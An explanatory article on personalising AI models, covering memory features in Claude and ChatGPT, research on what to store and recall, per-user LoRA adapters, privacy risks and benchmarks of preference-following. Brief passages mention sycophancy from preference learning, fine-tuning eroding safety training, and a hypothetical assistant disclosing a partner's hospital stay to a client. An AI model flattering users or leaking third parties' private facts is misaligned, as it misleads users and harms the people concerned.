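By default, Claude leaves sensitive subjects out of its notes, including health, race, ethnicity, religious beliefs, politics and gender identity. If Ana explained her nut allergy in September and turned on the setting for these subjects in October, she still has to mention the allergy again, because Claude doesn't go back and save what she typed earlier. This step is easy to miss, since she could reasonably assume that changing the setting was enough.

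Once the setting is on, a notice appears each time Claude saves something sensitive. If Ana uses an old version of the mobile app that can't show the notice, Claude doesn't save the item. If she declines the notice or later turns the setting off, Claude removes the sensitive notes it has saved. The setting covers the whole group of subjects, so she can't allow notes about allergies and exclude notes about politics. She can still delete individual notes afterwards.

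Claude won't save some kinds of information to memory, even if the user asks. Anthropic's help page lists government identity numbers, criminal history, financial account numbers and immigration status, and Claude tells the user when it can't save something because of these limits. The list makes sense for an assistant that can look up a number when it needs one. Ana's bank details have to appear on every invoice, for example, but the assistant can copy them from last month's. Immigration status is a harder case, because an interpreter on a work visa might want every job suggestion to fit the visa's conditions, and she would have to explain them each time.

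These accounts include no scores from Anthropic comparable to OpenAI's, so it is hard to say how often Claude saves the right things. A user can at least use the topic files to check whether Claude has saved the right things about her.

### Research on deciding what to store

In and colleagues ask whether a system can learn which conversations are worth storing for a particular person. One user may ask about recipes in passing, while another asks because she is changing her diet over several months. A system that applies the same rules to both will fill the limited memory it keeps for the first user with recipes.

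They built a test from 20 invented users. AI models generated each user's life history and conversations, with an average of 54 sessions over 17 months in the basic version. For some subjects the user needed the assistant to remember earlier sessions, and for others each session stood alone. The main measure is the *retention rate*, the share of the time for which a fact that should be in memory really is there:

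$$RR = \frac{\sum_{r} \sum_{t=t_{\text{start}}(r)}^{T(r)} \mathbb{I}(r \in \mathcal{M}_t)}{\sum_{r} \big(T(r) - t_{\text{start}}(r) + 1\big)}$$

Here $r$ is a fact worth keeping, $t_{\text{start}}(r)$ is the session in which it first comes up, and $T(r)$ is the last session in which the system should have it. $\mathcal{M}_t$ is the memory at session $t$, and the indicator $\mathbb{I}$ equals 1 if the fact is in memory and 0 if not. If Ana states a preference in session 10 that should last until session 59, the system should keep it for 50 sessions. A system that drops it after session 29 has kept it for 20 of those sessions, or 40%.

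In and colleagues put a *gate* in front of each memory system, which decides after every session whether to store anything from that session. They tried three versions. The first uses only the current session, and the second also uses short summaries of recent ones. The third keeps a running list of the user's projects and either assigns each session to a project or marks it as a one-off conversation.

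The third gate was the most accurate. On users with steady habits, it reached an F1 score of 0.844 out of 1. F1 combines the share of valuable sessions that the gate keeps with the share of kept sessions that are valuable. That score came from Qwen3-14B, a fairly small open model, which discarded 11.5% of the valuable sessions and stored 28% of the one-off ones. With the same method, GPT-5 mini discarded under 2% of the valuable sessions but stored 65% of the one-off ones, so it did little filtering.

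When the researchers told the systems which sessions were worth storing from, retention rose substantially and the systems answered more of the later questions correctly. The advantage was largest with room for only 100 or 200 notes, but it persisted at 500. It almost disappeared with the real gates. The project-based gate did only marginally better than storing from every session, and the two simpler gates did worse, probably because they discarded between 29% and 72% of the valuable sessions. Discarding a session loses everything in it, which does more harm than letting a useless note take up one place.

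The project-based gate also did badly when the user's habits changed. After a long project ended and the user went back to casual questions on the same subject, the gate kept assigning those questions to the old project, and its accuracy on those subjects collapsed. The gate that looked at one session at a time was unaffected. If Ana finishes a year of legal translation and then asks the occasional legal question, a project-based gate could keep saving her questions as if she were still doing that work.

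Real people mention constraints such as allergies in one-off conversations, and a gate that discards those conversations loses them. The test doesn't penalize this because the one-off conversations in its invented histories contain no facts worth keeping. Ana might mention her nut allergy only once, while choosing a restaurant, and even a gate that scored perfectly on the test would discard it. Deciding statement by statement would avoid this, but it would be slower and cost more.

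### Research on deciding what to recall

A stored note is useful only if the system finds it again. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Evoking User Memory*, propose a method called RF-Mem that chooses between a quick search and a slower one. The quick search is ordinary dense retrieval. The system first runs such a search as a trial and looks at the average similarity of the results. If the average is high, it uses the quick search, and if it is low, it uses the slower one. For averages in between, it converts the similarities into shares $p_i$ that add up to 1 and calculates their *entropy*, a measure of how evenly they are spread:

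$$H(p) = -\sum_{i} p_i \log p_i$$

With four notes and natural logarithms, entropy is about 0.17 if one note has a share of 0.97 and the others 0.01 each, and about 1.39 if all four have equal shares. A request about nuts in a recipe might produce the first pattern, because one note clearly fits. "How should I handle Keller?" might produce the second, because many notes are slightly relevant. The system uses the quick search when entropy is low and the slower one when it is high.

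The slower search sorts its first results into groups of similar notes and averages the embeddings in each group. It mixes each average with the request to form a new query, then searches again, for a limited number of rounds. A note about Keller's late payments could lead the search to one about Ana's rule of asking new clients for a deposit, even if the second note doesn't mention Keller.

Zhang and colleagues tested the method on PersonaMem, a set of simulated conversation histories with questions whose answers depend on the user's current preferences and past remarks. The figures are percentages of correct answers.

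| Length of history | No history | Whole history in the input | Quick search only | RF-Mem |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 32,000 tokens | 38.5 | 61.3 | 59.1 | 63.5 |
| 128,000 tokens | 31.2 | 32.3 | 52.6 | 53.9 |
| 1 million tokens | 27.3 | too long | 45.2 | 45.9 |

At 128,000 tokens, giving the model the whole history was barely better than giving it none, while a quick search added more than 20 points. Choosing between the two searches improved on the quick search by only 4.4 points on the shortest histories and 0.7 on the longest. Retrieval took about 4 to 6 milliseconds on average, so there is little reason not to use the extra search. But it doesn't solve the problem of long histories, where even the best method answered fewer than half the questions correctly.

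The type of question affected the score more than the search method did. On the shortest histories, RF-Mem scored 95% on questions about why the user's preferences had changed, but only 27% on requests for new ideas. The reasons for a past change are somewhere in the history, whereas a new idea has to fit the user's tastes without repeating what she has already tried, and no single note contains it.

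## Training a model on one person's data

A note such as "Prefers short emails" covers one fact about how Ana writes. Her sent mail shows far more, such as how she greets a client of ten years, or when she apologises for a delay and when she only explains it. She has probably never put these habits into words, so neither she nor the assistant is likely to describe them well in notes. The model can still learn them by training on her emails. A developer takes one of Ana's emails, gives the model the first few words, and adjusts the weights to make the rest of the email more likely. After many repetitions across many emails, the model should write more like her.

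Adjusting all the weights for every user would take too much storage, whereas per-user adapters are far smaller. The model in Salemi and Zamani's experiments occupies 45 GB, so separate copies for a million users would need 45,000 TB.

### How low-rank adaptation works

Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*, introduced what is now the usual way to make an adapter, *low-rank adaptation*. Most of a language model's weights belong to matrices, which are rectangular tables of numbers. At each step, the model multiplies a matrix $W$ by a list of numbers $x$ that represents the text it is processing. Low-rank adaptation leaves $W$ fixed and adds the product of two thin matrices, $B$ and $A$:

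$$h = Wx + BAx$$

Here $h$ is the output. If $W$ has $d$ rows and $k$ columns, then $B$ has $d$ rows and $r$ columns, and $A$ has $r$ rows and $k$ columns. The developer chooses the *rank* $r$, which is usually small. $A$ reduces the input to $r$ numbers, each measuring how strongly the input shows some feature, and $B$ converts those numbers into a change to the output.

At rank 8, the adapter can therefore respond to only eight features at each matrix. Hu and colleagues found that even a rank of one or two could be enough to adapt GPT-3, an OpenAI model whose matrices allow ranks up to 12,288. But they were adapting it to tasks such as turning questions into database queries, and learning a person's habits may require a higher rank.

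Before training, $A$ contains random numbers and $B$ contains only zeros, so $BA$ is zero and the adapted model behaves exactly like the general one. Training changes $A$ and $B$ but not $W$.

The saving is easy to calculate. A matrix with 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns has

$$4{,}096 \times 4{,}096 = 16{,}777{,}216$$

weights. At rank 8, the two thin matrices together have

$$8 \times (4{,}096 + 4{,}096) = 65{,}536$$

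which is 256 times fewer. If the adapter covers 64 such matrices, it has 4,194,304 numbers. In 16-bit form each number takes two bytes, so the adapter takes about 8.4 MB, the size of a few phone photos. Adapters for 100 million users would take about 839 TB.

Published figures for real adapters are similar or higher. In *Does Every User Need a Private LoRA?*, Sui, Malla and colleagues (2026) calculated that 1,024 adapters for Llama-2-7B, an open model from Meta, take 8.60 GB, or about 8.4 MB each. Each adapter has 4.19 million numbers. Salemi and Zamani's adapters cover more kinds of matrix in a larger model and take 55 MB each at rank 8. Salemi and Zamani estimate that a service with 100 million users would need 20,000 TB if its adapters averaged 200 MB.

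When Ana sends a request, the provider loads her adapter alongside the general model. It can instead add $BA$ to $W$ beforehand, so her answers take no longer than anyone else's. But then the machine can't easily process her request in the same batch as another user's, because each user needs a different $W$. Keeping the adapters separate makes such batches easier but slows the answers somewhat.

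### Retrieval and adapters on the same tasks

Salemi and Zamani compared adapters with retrieval on LaMP, a benchmark for personalised language models that is widely used in this research. Each test item in its seven tasks contains a request, a profile of documents from one user, and the right answer for that user, such as the subject line she gave an email.

They used FlanT5-XXL, an open Google model with 11 billion weights, and trained each adapter on a single user's profile. If the profile contained pairs, such as emails and their subject lines, the model learned to produce one from the other. If it contained only text, such as tweets, the model learned to complete each text from its first part. They trained on each profile 50 times and tried adapter ranks of 8, 16, 32 and 64. For the combined method, they gave retrieved documents to the model with the user's adapter attached.

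The table shows results for rank-64 adapters and for the retrieval system that chooses a search method for each request. The text-writing scores measure word overlap with what the user actually wrote.

| Task and measure | No personalisation | Adapter | Retrieval | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing which of two papers an author cited (accuracy) | 0.502 | 0.506 | 0.672 | 0.671 |
| Tagging films (accuracy) | 0.359 | 0.359 | 0.430 | 0.430 |
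| Predicting product ratings (error, lower is better) | 0.308 | 0.301 | 0.264 | 0.259 |
| Writing news headlines (overlap) | 0.176 | 0.178 | 0.203 | 0.203 |
| Writing titles of academic papers (overlap) | 0.478 | 0.478 | 0.480 | 0.479 |
| Writing email subject lines (overlap) | 0.335 | 0.343 | 0.433 | 0.437 |
| Paraphrasing tweets (overlap) | 0.449 | 0.449 | 0.461 | 0.460 |

On average, retrieval improved on the general model by 14.92%, adapters by 1.07%, and the two together by 15.98%. These are relative gains, so a rise from 0.335 to 0.433 counts as 29%. On these figures, adding an adapter to retrieval is hardly worthwhile, since it brought only slight gains on four of the seven tasks.

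Salemi and Zamani attribute the weak results for adapters mainly to a lack of data. In five of the seven tasks, adapters were more likely to help users with larger profiles. They have a good explanation for the clearest exception, writing academic titles. Researchers with many papers tend to be senior, and senior researchers often don't write the papers that carry their names. In 17 of the 18 cases where the adapter made results worse, the user wasn't the main author of most papers in the profile. The same could happen to Ana if her sent folder is full of forwarded text that clients wrote.

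The adapters helped most on email subject lines, improving scores by about 2.4%, even though those users had only about 56 emails each on average. Salemi and Zamani suggest that training on the emails taught the model something new because they come from a private collection, whereas it had probably seen much of the public text in the other tasks during its general training. This is plausible, but the evidence is thin, because the adapters also reduced the error on product ratings, a task built from public reviews, by about 2.3%. Retrieval raised the email scores by 29%, so the old emails clearly contained useful patterns that the adapters mostly failed to learn.

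There are other reasons not to treat 1.07% as the general value of an adapter. The experiments used only one model. For the citation task, the adapters learned to write abstracts from titles, which is poor preparation for choosing between two papers, and accuracy stayed close to chance. Film tagging didn't improve at all after 50 passes over an average of 87 tagged films, which is odd and may mean the training settings didn't suit the task.

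Testing more models would have taken a lot more processor time. Salemi and Zamani trained 37,560 adapters and used over 10,000 hours on A100 graphics processors, or about 16 minutes per adapter if all that time is divided evenly among them. At that rate, training one adapter for each of 100 million users would take almost 27 million processor hours, plus more to retrain the adapters whenever users' habits changed.

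### Tests on users with longer histories

Tan, Zeng and colleagues (2024) got considerably better results from adapters in *Democratizing Large Language Models via Personalized Parameter-Efficient Fine-tuning*. They selected the 100 users with the longest histories for each LaMP task. They left out the email task because they couldn't get the private data, and treated film tagging and news categorisation as separate tasks. Before training the personal adapters, they trained Llama-2-7B on each task with other people's data, so each adapter only had to learn what was particular to its user. On film tagging, accuracy rose from 47.8% without personalisation to 60.0% with an adapter, 62.2% with four retrieved items and 64.5% with both.

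Retrieving four items still beat using the adapter alone on five of the seven tasks. Combining the two methods beat either one alone on six tasks, and the adapter alone did best on the seventh, product ratings. Salemi and Zamani's ranking mostly held, but the gap between the methods was far smaller.

Sui and colleagues found the opposite ranking in October 2026. They tested the same kind of adapter on Llama-2-7B, with users who averaged between 56 and 960 past records, depending on the task. Adapters beat retrieval on five of six tasks, including film tagging, where they scored 61.9% against 55.2%. But the retrieval system supplied only one past record per request. In Tan and colleagues' results, adapters also did much better against retrieval of one item than against retrieval of four. An assistant with a modern context window can easily retrieve more than one email, so Sui and colleagues'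 comparison probably favors adapters.

An adapter has a clearer advantage when nothing in the user's history resembles the request. Tan and colleagues simulated this by keeping only the 100 items least similar to each request. For academic titles, retrieval's score fell from 0.505 to 0.475, which is about the score with no personalisation, while the adapter's fell from 0.519 to 0.493. If Ana writes her first letter of condolence to a client, a search of her mailbox may return nothing useful, but an adapter could still reproduce some of her tone.

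An adapter would be a poor place to store the nut allergy or Friday's deadline, because nobody can check which facts it has learned. *LoRA-generating hypernetworks for efficient on-device LLM generative personalization* (Augenstein, Ding and colleagues, 2026) similarly recommends its adapters for a user's long-term style and retrieval for the details of a particular request, such as a party invitation.

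All these experiments used small or fairly old models on one narrow task at a time. Tan and colleagues list the single task as a limitation, along with the fact that people's interests change and sometimes conflict. The experiments don't show how training an adapter on ten years of mixed correspondence would affect a current assistant that also plans dinners and reads contracts.

### Adapters that depend on other users

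Training on Ana's phone would keep her emails there, but Augenstein and colleagues, most of them at Google, think it requires too much computation. Training a model takes far more memory than running it, and phones already run models about as large as they can hold. The researchers propose using a *hypernetwork*, a second network that takes examples of the user's writing as input and produces the adapter directly. Google would train the hypernetwork once on many people's data, and the phone would only have to run it.

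Augenstein and colleagues tested the generated adapters with models of one and two billion weights on product reviews, Reddit posts and academic titles. The adapters had the best or nearly the best word overlap in every set-up. For reviews and posts, they improved results for more than three-quarters of users in almost all set-ups. Examples placed in the model's input did worst on this measure, possibly because the models were so small. The researchers expect the method to fail for users who write unlike anyone in the training data, and think that only actually training a model on such a person's text would help much.

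Other papers give less reason for optimism about generated adapters. *Instant Personalized Large Language Model Adaptation via Hypernetwork* (2025) treats the performance of separately trained adapters as "oracle performance", roughly the best that generated ones could be expected to achieve. When Sui and colleagues tested that paper's method, it scored below separately trained adapters on five of six tasks.

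Sui and colleagues also examined how much of a personal adapter is specific to its user. They took the main directions of change in one group of users' adapters and looked for them in other users' adapters. Just 32 directions, under 1% of those available, accounted for 54% to 68% of the total change, measured by its squared size. Their method therefore learns a set of shared adapter parts from many users, combines a few of them for each request, and fits only eight numbers (16 bytes) to the individual. It scored best on every measure in their tests, though they were testing their own method.

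The saving comes with a loss of privacy. *Beyond Retrieval* (2026) describes another such method, Personalized Pieces, which trains adapters for selected "sharers" and assembles a new user's adapter from parts of theirs. If Ana were a sharer, strangers would use weights trained on her emails. Salemi and Zamani avoided shared adapters for this reason.

### Learning from the user's reactions

The adapters in these comparisons learned from things people had written or rated for other purposes. An assistant could also learn from Ana's reactions to its answers. The survey *Personalization Meets Safety* (Luo, Han and colleagues, 2026) lists ratings, clicks, corrections and choices between answers as possible signals. If Ana cuts the assistant's four-paragraph draft to three sentences, her request and the edited version make a training pair, like an old email and its subject line.

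A choice between two drafts needs another step, because it shows only which one she liked better. A common approach is to train a *reward model*, which gives each answer a score $r$, so that the scores predict her choices:

$$P(\text{Ana prefers } a \text{ to } b) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r(a) - r(b))}}$$

If the short draft scores 2 and the long one scores 1, the predicted chance that she picks the short one is about 73%. Further training then adjusts the adapter to produce answers that score highly.

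LaMP's profiles contain no reactions to a model's answers, so LaMP can't test this approach and the figures for adapters above don't apply to it. In practice, Ana may rate only a few answers a month, and a thumbs-up doesn't show whether she liked the length, the tone or the news that her invoice was correct. Luo and colleagues also warn that learning from preferences can encourage sycophancy.

### Privacy beyond the separation of users

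Salemi and Zamani's definition of privacy covers only leaks from one user to another. Every adapter they trained meets that definition, but Ana faces other privacy risks too.

Ana's data includes other people's private information, such as Keller's rates and her partner's medical letter. Both count as Ana's under this definition because they are in her mailbox, so it doesn't protect Keller or her partner.

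Another risk is that if the provider trains and stores the adapter, its staff and anyone who breaks into its systems may have access to both the adapter and the emails. Tan and colleagues present adapters as a way for people to own their personalised models, and advise those who put privacy first to avoid retrieval, which sends their history to a central model. But using an adapter without retrieval protects Ana's privacy only if she trains and runs the adapter on hardware she controls.

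The adapter itself may also leak the data it was trained on. A language model can reproduce passages from its training text, and this is more likely when the text is repeated many times, as it is in fifty passes over a small profile. Someone with access to Ana's adapted model could type the beginning of a sentence from one of her emails and see whether the model completes it with her words.

It is also possible to test whether training included a particular sentence $s$. The tester compares the probability that the adapted model gives the sentence with the probability that the general model gives it:

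$$\log p_{\theta+\Delta}(s) - \log p_\theta(s)$$

Suppose the general model gives "Keller pays €0.12 a word" a probability of one in a billion, and Ana's adapted model gives it one in a million. This thousandfold increase suggests that her training data contained that sentence or something very similar. The test requires the probabilities from both models, which someone who stole Ana's adapter could get if it was made for an open model.

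An adapter may reveal something that no single email states. Luo and colleagues list inferring sensitive attributes among the risks of personalised models. If Ana's adapted model keeps suggesting that she move meetings because of hospital appointments, a reader could guess that someone close to her is ill. It is hard to say how often any of these attacks would succeed against one person's adapter, because Salemi and Zamani, Tan and colleagues, and Sui and colleagues measured the quality of the answers, not how much of a profile an outsider could recover.

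Training can also affect behaviour unrelated to Ana's style. Luo and colleagues cite evidence that even harmless training data can gradually weaken a model's safety training. An adapted model may therefore comply with a request that the general model would refuse, even if users are kept separate.

Finally, an adapter weakens the limits Ana sets on access. Retrieved passages affect only the requests that need them, but an adapter trained on her contracts folder can affect every answer, even after she revokes access to the folder.

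### Training the provider's shared model

A provider that doesn't build Ana an adapter can still train its general model on her conversations. Salemi and Zamani fear that this kind of training will let one user's information reach another.

A general model trained on Ana's emails is less likely to reproduce any one of them than her adapter is, because the emails would be a tiny part of the general model's training data but all of the adapter's. However, millions of people can query the general model, while few should ever have access to her adapter.

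Personal files can contribute to this training indirectly. Under the Gemini policy that Venkatachary describes, Google trains on prompts, responses, and the excerpts and inferences used to answer the prompts, but not directly on the user's inbox or photo library. If Ana asks when her partner's next appointment is, the relevant line of the medical letter could count as an excerpt and "her partner is receiving treatment" as an inference.

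A hypernetwork falls between a personal adapter and a shared model. It makes adapters for individuals, but learns to do so from many people's data. Augenstein and colleagues propose training it on real users' data, so that fewer people are unlike anyone it has learned from. They would use *federated learning*, which trains a common model on data held on many separate devices. In the version they favour, the heavy computation runs in a protected part of a server that is meant to keep even the operator from seeing the data.

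This limits who sees the emails during training but not what the finished hypernetwork may have learned from them. For that, Augenstein and colleagues suggest *differential privacy*, a mathematical limit on how much any one person's data can change the result. Developers usually meet the limit by adding random noise during training. Stronger protection needs more noise, which tends to make the adapters worse. Augenstein and colleagues haven't yet tried it with their hypernetwork, so it isn't known how much of the improvement would remain.

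## Deciding what may be read and what may be remembered

Ana could let the assistant open her contract with Keller, keep a note of what the contract allows, or include it in the training data for an adapter. Opening the file is best when she needs the exact wording of a clause. But a one-line note is enough to record that she likes short emails, so the assistant doesn't have to search her mailbox for evidence each time she wants one.

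| | Scoped access | Memory | Per-user adapter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exactness | Original wording, if the search finds the right passage | Usually a paraphrase, sometimes a guess | Tendencies only, with no wording to quote |
| Freshness | As current as the file | As current as the last update to the note | As current as the last training run |
| Can the user see what the assistant used? | Often, through citations | Partly: she can read notes, but not always tell which ones affected an answer | No |
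| How long an error lasts | Usually one answer | Until someone corrects the note | Until someone retrains or removes the adapter |
| What ends the arrangement | Revoking the permission | Deleting the note | Deleting the adapter itself |

An adapter can at best learn broad habits, and in tests retrieval often worked better even for those. So for any single fact, Ana is choosing between letting the model read it from a file and saving it as a note.

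It is easy to underestimate how long an error in a note lasts. If the assistant misreads clause 8, one answer is wrong, and the next time she asks, it reads the clause afresh. (An expired contract left in the folder is worse, since it can mislead every search that finds it.) Now suppose the assistant has saved a wrong note, Ana starts 30 chats a week, and the note affects one answer in 20% of them. Over eight weeks that comes to

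$$30 \times 0.20 \times 8 = 48$$

answers. Some of the 48 will be fine anyway. "Prefers brief answers" does no harm when the right answer is brief. But if Ana spots the note after two weeks, it has affected only 12 answers, so it is worth reading through new notes early.

### Six questions to ask about each item

1. Does the source change? If so, the assistant should read it when a request calls for it, because a copy can go out of date without anyone noticing.
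2. Must the wording be exact? If so, it should again read the source.
3. How often does the assistant need the item? A note is worth keeping if it helps most weeks. Ana can look up or type in something that matters twice a year.
4. Is it sensitive? Then the assistant shouldn't save it unless Ana has decided that it should.
5. Is it about someone else? Then the assistant shouldn't keep it without that person's agreement. Ordinary working details, such as the file format Keller wants, are a reasonable exception.
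6. What does an error cost? If someone could get hurt or lose a lot of money, Ana should write the note herself, check what the system saved, and have a second safeguard.

The six questions cover, in order, whether a note would work, whether anyone should keep one, and how carefully to check it. Ana should answer all six for every item, because a later answer can override an earlier one.

Sensitive information in an assistant's notes can leak even if outsiders can't open them. Li, Xiao and colleagues (2026) showed in *Inferring Hidden User Models from the Behavior of Personalized LLM Agents* that someone who only exchanges ordinary requests with a user's assistant can infer hidden information from its choices.

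### Sorting Ana's five items

The assistant reads the contracts in their folder and does not copy them into its notes, because they change, their wording matters, and they contain Keller's rates.

The Friday deadline can also change, so Ana should put it in her calendar and let the assistant read the calendar. If Keller moves the date to Tuesday, Ana has only one entry to correct, unless the assistant has also saved "due Friday" from a chat.

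The user's preference for short emails belongs in memory because it rarely changes, doesn't need to be recorded word for word, is useful almost daily, and reveals little about her. A mistake would waste only a minute of her time. The only thing to check is that the note mentions emails.

It is harder to decide where to store the nut allergy. It is stable and matters whenever she plans a meal, which suggests saving it as a note, but it is also health information, and a mistake could put her in hospital. Leaving it in a doctor's letter won't work, because a search prompted by a request for a dinner menu is unlikely to return a medical file. Relying on the assistant to pick it up from conversation is also risky, as an experiment on this problem shows.

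Zhu, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Will My Assistant Remember My Allergy?*, wrote 100 artificial conversations in which a user asks for reminders, weather and shopping lists, and mentions facts such as a drug allergy in passing. A small open model with the whole conversation available recalled these facts 97% of the time. When the researchers compressed the model's cache, its internal record of text it has already processed, to 20% of its size before asking about the facts, recall fell to between 0% and 1%. The compression methods selected what to keep before the question was available, and a passing remark about a rash didn't stand out among the user's requests.

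When the same model first extracted lasting facts into notes, recall was 51%, because it never wrote the other facts down. The test used a single untuned instruction, so a commercial memory system may well do better. Even so, Ana shouldn't rely on the system to notice her allergy. Zhu and colleagues suggest that an assistant should confirm such a fact when storing it, so the user can correct it immediately.

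Ana should therefore dictate the note herself, for example "I am allergic to all nuts, including traces. This applies to food I am going to eat." The second sentence stops the model from removing the walnut tart from a menu she is translating. She should then open the saved note and check that it still includes both sentences. In Claude, she has to turn on the setting for sensitive topics before dictating the note.

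The assistant should not remember the medical letter in any form. The letter is sensitive, it concerns Ana's partner, almost none of her requests need it, and a leak could do harm that deleting a note wouldn't undo. A note that Ana is "not available on Thursday mornings" would let the assistant avoid booking client calls during hospital appointments without storing the diagnosis. If her partner wants help understanding the letter, Ana can use it in one chat that the assistant doesn't save.

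### When reading a source leads to remembering it

This sorting depends on the assistant keeping what it reads out of its notes, which it doesn't always do. According to OpenAI, when memory is on, ChatGPT may use eligible information it accesses through connected Google apps for personalisation. Suppose Ana connects Gmail and asks when she is free next week, and ChatGPT finds the hospital appointment in her mail. Her partner's treatment could then influence a later chat about something else. The assistant could also save its misreading of a clause as a note, and an error that would otherwise have spoiled one answer would then affect dozens.

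There are limits on what ChatGPT remembers, but Ana can't easily predict them. OpenAI's *Data sharing and privacy for apps in ChatGPT* explains that some app calls, sensitive sources and research workflows can block new memories. ChatGPT may also share relevant existing memories with an app it uses. Where the feature is available, connected data can also shape the prompts ChatGPT suggests before Ana has asked anything. These suggestions have a separate switch.

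Claude has a stricter rule for linked Personal Finance accounts. Anthropic says that once Claude has used them in a chat, it is designed not to save anything from that chat to memory or search the chat later. The rule depends on which connection Claude used, so Claude doesn't have to recognise which sentences are sensitive. But if Ana mentions a new client in the same chat, Claude won't save that either. A similar rule for mailboxes would keep her partner's letter out of memory, but it would also stop the assistant from learning anything useful in chats about her mail.

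Unless a provider promises something like this for a particular source, Ana should assume that an assistant allowed to read the source may also remember what it reads. That is a good reason to turn memory off before connecting her mailbox, or not to connect it at all.

### How reliably models follow preferences

Even a correct note helps only if the model acts on it. Zhao, Hong and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Do LLMs Recognize Your Preferences?* with PrefEval, a set of 1,000 preferences, each paired with a later request to which an ordinary answer would probably violate the preference. In one example, a user who dislikes jazz asks what to do in New Orleans. The user either states the preference outright or reveals it in one of two indirect ways, and up to 100,000 tokens of unrelated chat separate it from the request.

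With no further help, most of the models followed fewer than 10% of the preferences after ten turns of conversation. A one-sentence reminder to consider the user's preferences greatly improved some models' scores. On restaurant requests after 300 turns, it raised the score of OpenAI's o1-preview from 14% to 98%, so that model had evidently been able to find the preference but hadn't used it. After ten turns, the reminder raised Gemini 1.5 Pro's score from 7% to 91%, but after 300 turns the model scored 5% even with the reminder. These models date from 2024, so the absolute numbers are out of date.

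The pattern still holds in newer models, though the earlier scores are out of date. In *Towards Natural Personalization*, Guo, Li and colleagues (2026) tested models including GPT-5 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro on 1,300 preferences of 100 invented users. Scores fell as the history grew longer and users expressed their preferences less directly. For the GPT-5 models, with 142,000 tokens of history, a reminder worked about as well as retrieval, but with 247,000 tokens, retrieval worked better.

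Most people don't state their preferences directly to a chatbot. *PersonaMem-v2* (Jiang, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) simulated 1,000 users who reveal theirs indirectly, for example by asking for help with an email that mentions what they eat. OpenAI's models of the time, including GPT-5, generally chose the answer that suited the user in 37% to 48% of cases, compared with 25% for guessing among the four options. When they had to tell the user's own preferences from someone else's, they were correct only 17.5% of the time. This matters more for Ana than for most users, because her clients wrote much of the text she pastes into chats.

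The same researchers trained a small model to keep a readable note of at most 2,000 tokens about each user. It scored 55%, against 46% for GPT-5 with the full history of 32,000 tokens. The small model had been trained on 18,000 similar questions, so the comparison rather favours it, but the result suggests that answers based on a short note Ana can read and correct needn't be less accurate than answers based on the whole history.

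Preferences also change without the user saying so. *HorizonBench* (Li, Paranjape and colleagues, 2026) tests this with six months of generated conversation for each of 360 simulated users. In one case, a user who likes Socratic discussion becomes a chief executive and then wants direct advice, but she mentions only the new job. The model has to choose among five answers, and when a preference has changed, one of them fits the old preference.

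The best of 25 models, Claude Opus 4.5, chose correctly 52.8% of the time. The researchers kept only questions that five models had answered incorrectly without the history, so this score doesn't show how often assistants get everyday requests wrong. When models were wrong, they picked the outdated answer only slightly more often than if they had spread their errors evenly (29% of the time on average, compared with 25%).

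The follow-up test on 200 questions is more useful to Ana. GPT-6 Astra scored 28.5% with the full history and Gemini 4 Argon 63.5%, and neither did better with only the relevant conversations. Their scores rose by 22 and 11 points when the user stated the change in one added sentence. Retrieval didn't help. A search by matching words found the conversation about the life event for 18.5% of the questions, less than the 22.1% expected by chance, since someone describing a new job doesn't mention how she likes her advice. So if Ana starts wanting longer emails, she should say so or edit the note.

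She may not have to do this often. The researchers also surveyed 160 real people over 13 weeks and found that 17.5% of the new experiences they had planned were followed by a large shift in at least two related preferences.

Assistants that act on a user's behalf also need some information that isn't in any file or note. *iPrefBench* (Ning, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) tested seven models on 130 vague tasks on a simulated iPhone, with a history of 3,051 things the phone's owner had done. For "book me my usual restaurant for tomorrow", the model could infer the restaurant from past bookings but had to ask about the time and the number of guests.

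Claude Opus 5 did best. It carried out 91.6% of the required actions, such as making a booking, but got everything right in only 47.7% of tasks. It made 76% of the choices correctly when the history contained the answer and 51% when only the user knew. It asked about just 44% of the details it should have, and about a third of its questions were unnecessary. The researchers chose answers that differed from the apps' default settings where they could, so guessing probably fails less often in ordinary use. The test also has only one invented owner. Still, Ana might not notice a booking for the wrong number of people until she arrives, because it looks finished.

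### Constraints that must never fail

A success rate that is good enough for email style can be far too low for an allergy. Suppose the assistant takes Ana's allergy into account in 97% of meal plans, and she asks for one every week. If each failure is independent of the others, the chance of at least one in a year is

$$1 - 0.97^{52} \approx 0.79$$

At 99% reliability it is still about 41%. Many of these failures would be harmless because most dinners contain no nuts, but Ana can't tell beforehand which failures will do harm.

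Tests of medical constraints have given results well below 97%. *MedMemoryBench* (2026) includes 87 safety-critical questions about five simulated patients, and Letta, a system that manages an assistant's memory, answered 60 of them correctly. It did worst, at 58.3%, on questions where it had to apply a constraint specific to the patient. *User as Code* (2026) reports much better results for a system that stores information about the user as executable code. The system scored 100% on standard scenarios and 85% on hard ones, in which the user never asks about the danger and the assistant has to notice a conflict between facts from different sessions.

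So Ana should mention the allergy in every request for a meal plan and treat the note only as a backup. She should also ask for a full list of ingredients and read it before she cooks, since a model can ignore an allergy even when the request mentions it.

A developer can add two safeguards. First, the assistant can state what it has on record before it suggests food, as in "I have no record of any food allergies. Is that right?" Zhu and colleagues recommend this kind of question for medicines, because it lets the user see that a fact is missing. Second, an ordinary program can compare every ingredient list with the allergies the user has confirmed and withhold any recipe that contains a match. This check doesn't depend on the model's memory, but its word list has to include marzipan, praline and pesto as well as "nuts".

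## Keeping personal details out of answers where they do not belong

An assistant that always remembers Ana's nut allergy can still mention it where it is irrelevant. Suppose she asks what "force majeure" means in a contract, and the answer ends with advice on nut-free snacks for long working days. The advice is annoying, but she can see it and skip it.

Narrowing is harder to notice. If Ana asks for ideas for a weekend away and the assistant lists only towns hosting translation conferences, each suggestion may look reasonable. She can't tell from the answer that the assistant would also have suggested the lake and the hiking trail to a stranger.

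The assistant can also disclose a fact in a setting where it doesn't belong. Suppose it writes to Keller that his translation is late because Ana's partner is in hospital. The fact is true and relevant to the delay, but Keller shouldn't have it. Whether a disclosure is inappropriate depends on who receives it, so Ana has to consider the recipient when she reviews a draft.

### Contextual integrity

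The usual theory behind this last judgement is *contextual integrity*, which the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum set out in 2004. It holds that privacy depends on whether information flows in a way that fits the setting where someone shared it. What fits depends on who sends the information, who receives it, whom it concerns, and what people in that setting expect. *CIMemories* (Mireshghallah, Mangaokar and colleagues, 2025) uses the theory to test assistants with memory, and defines a privacy violation as a flow of information that breaks social norms.

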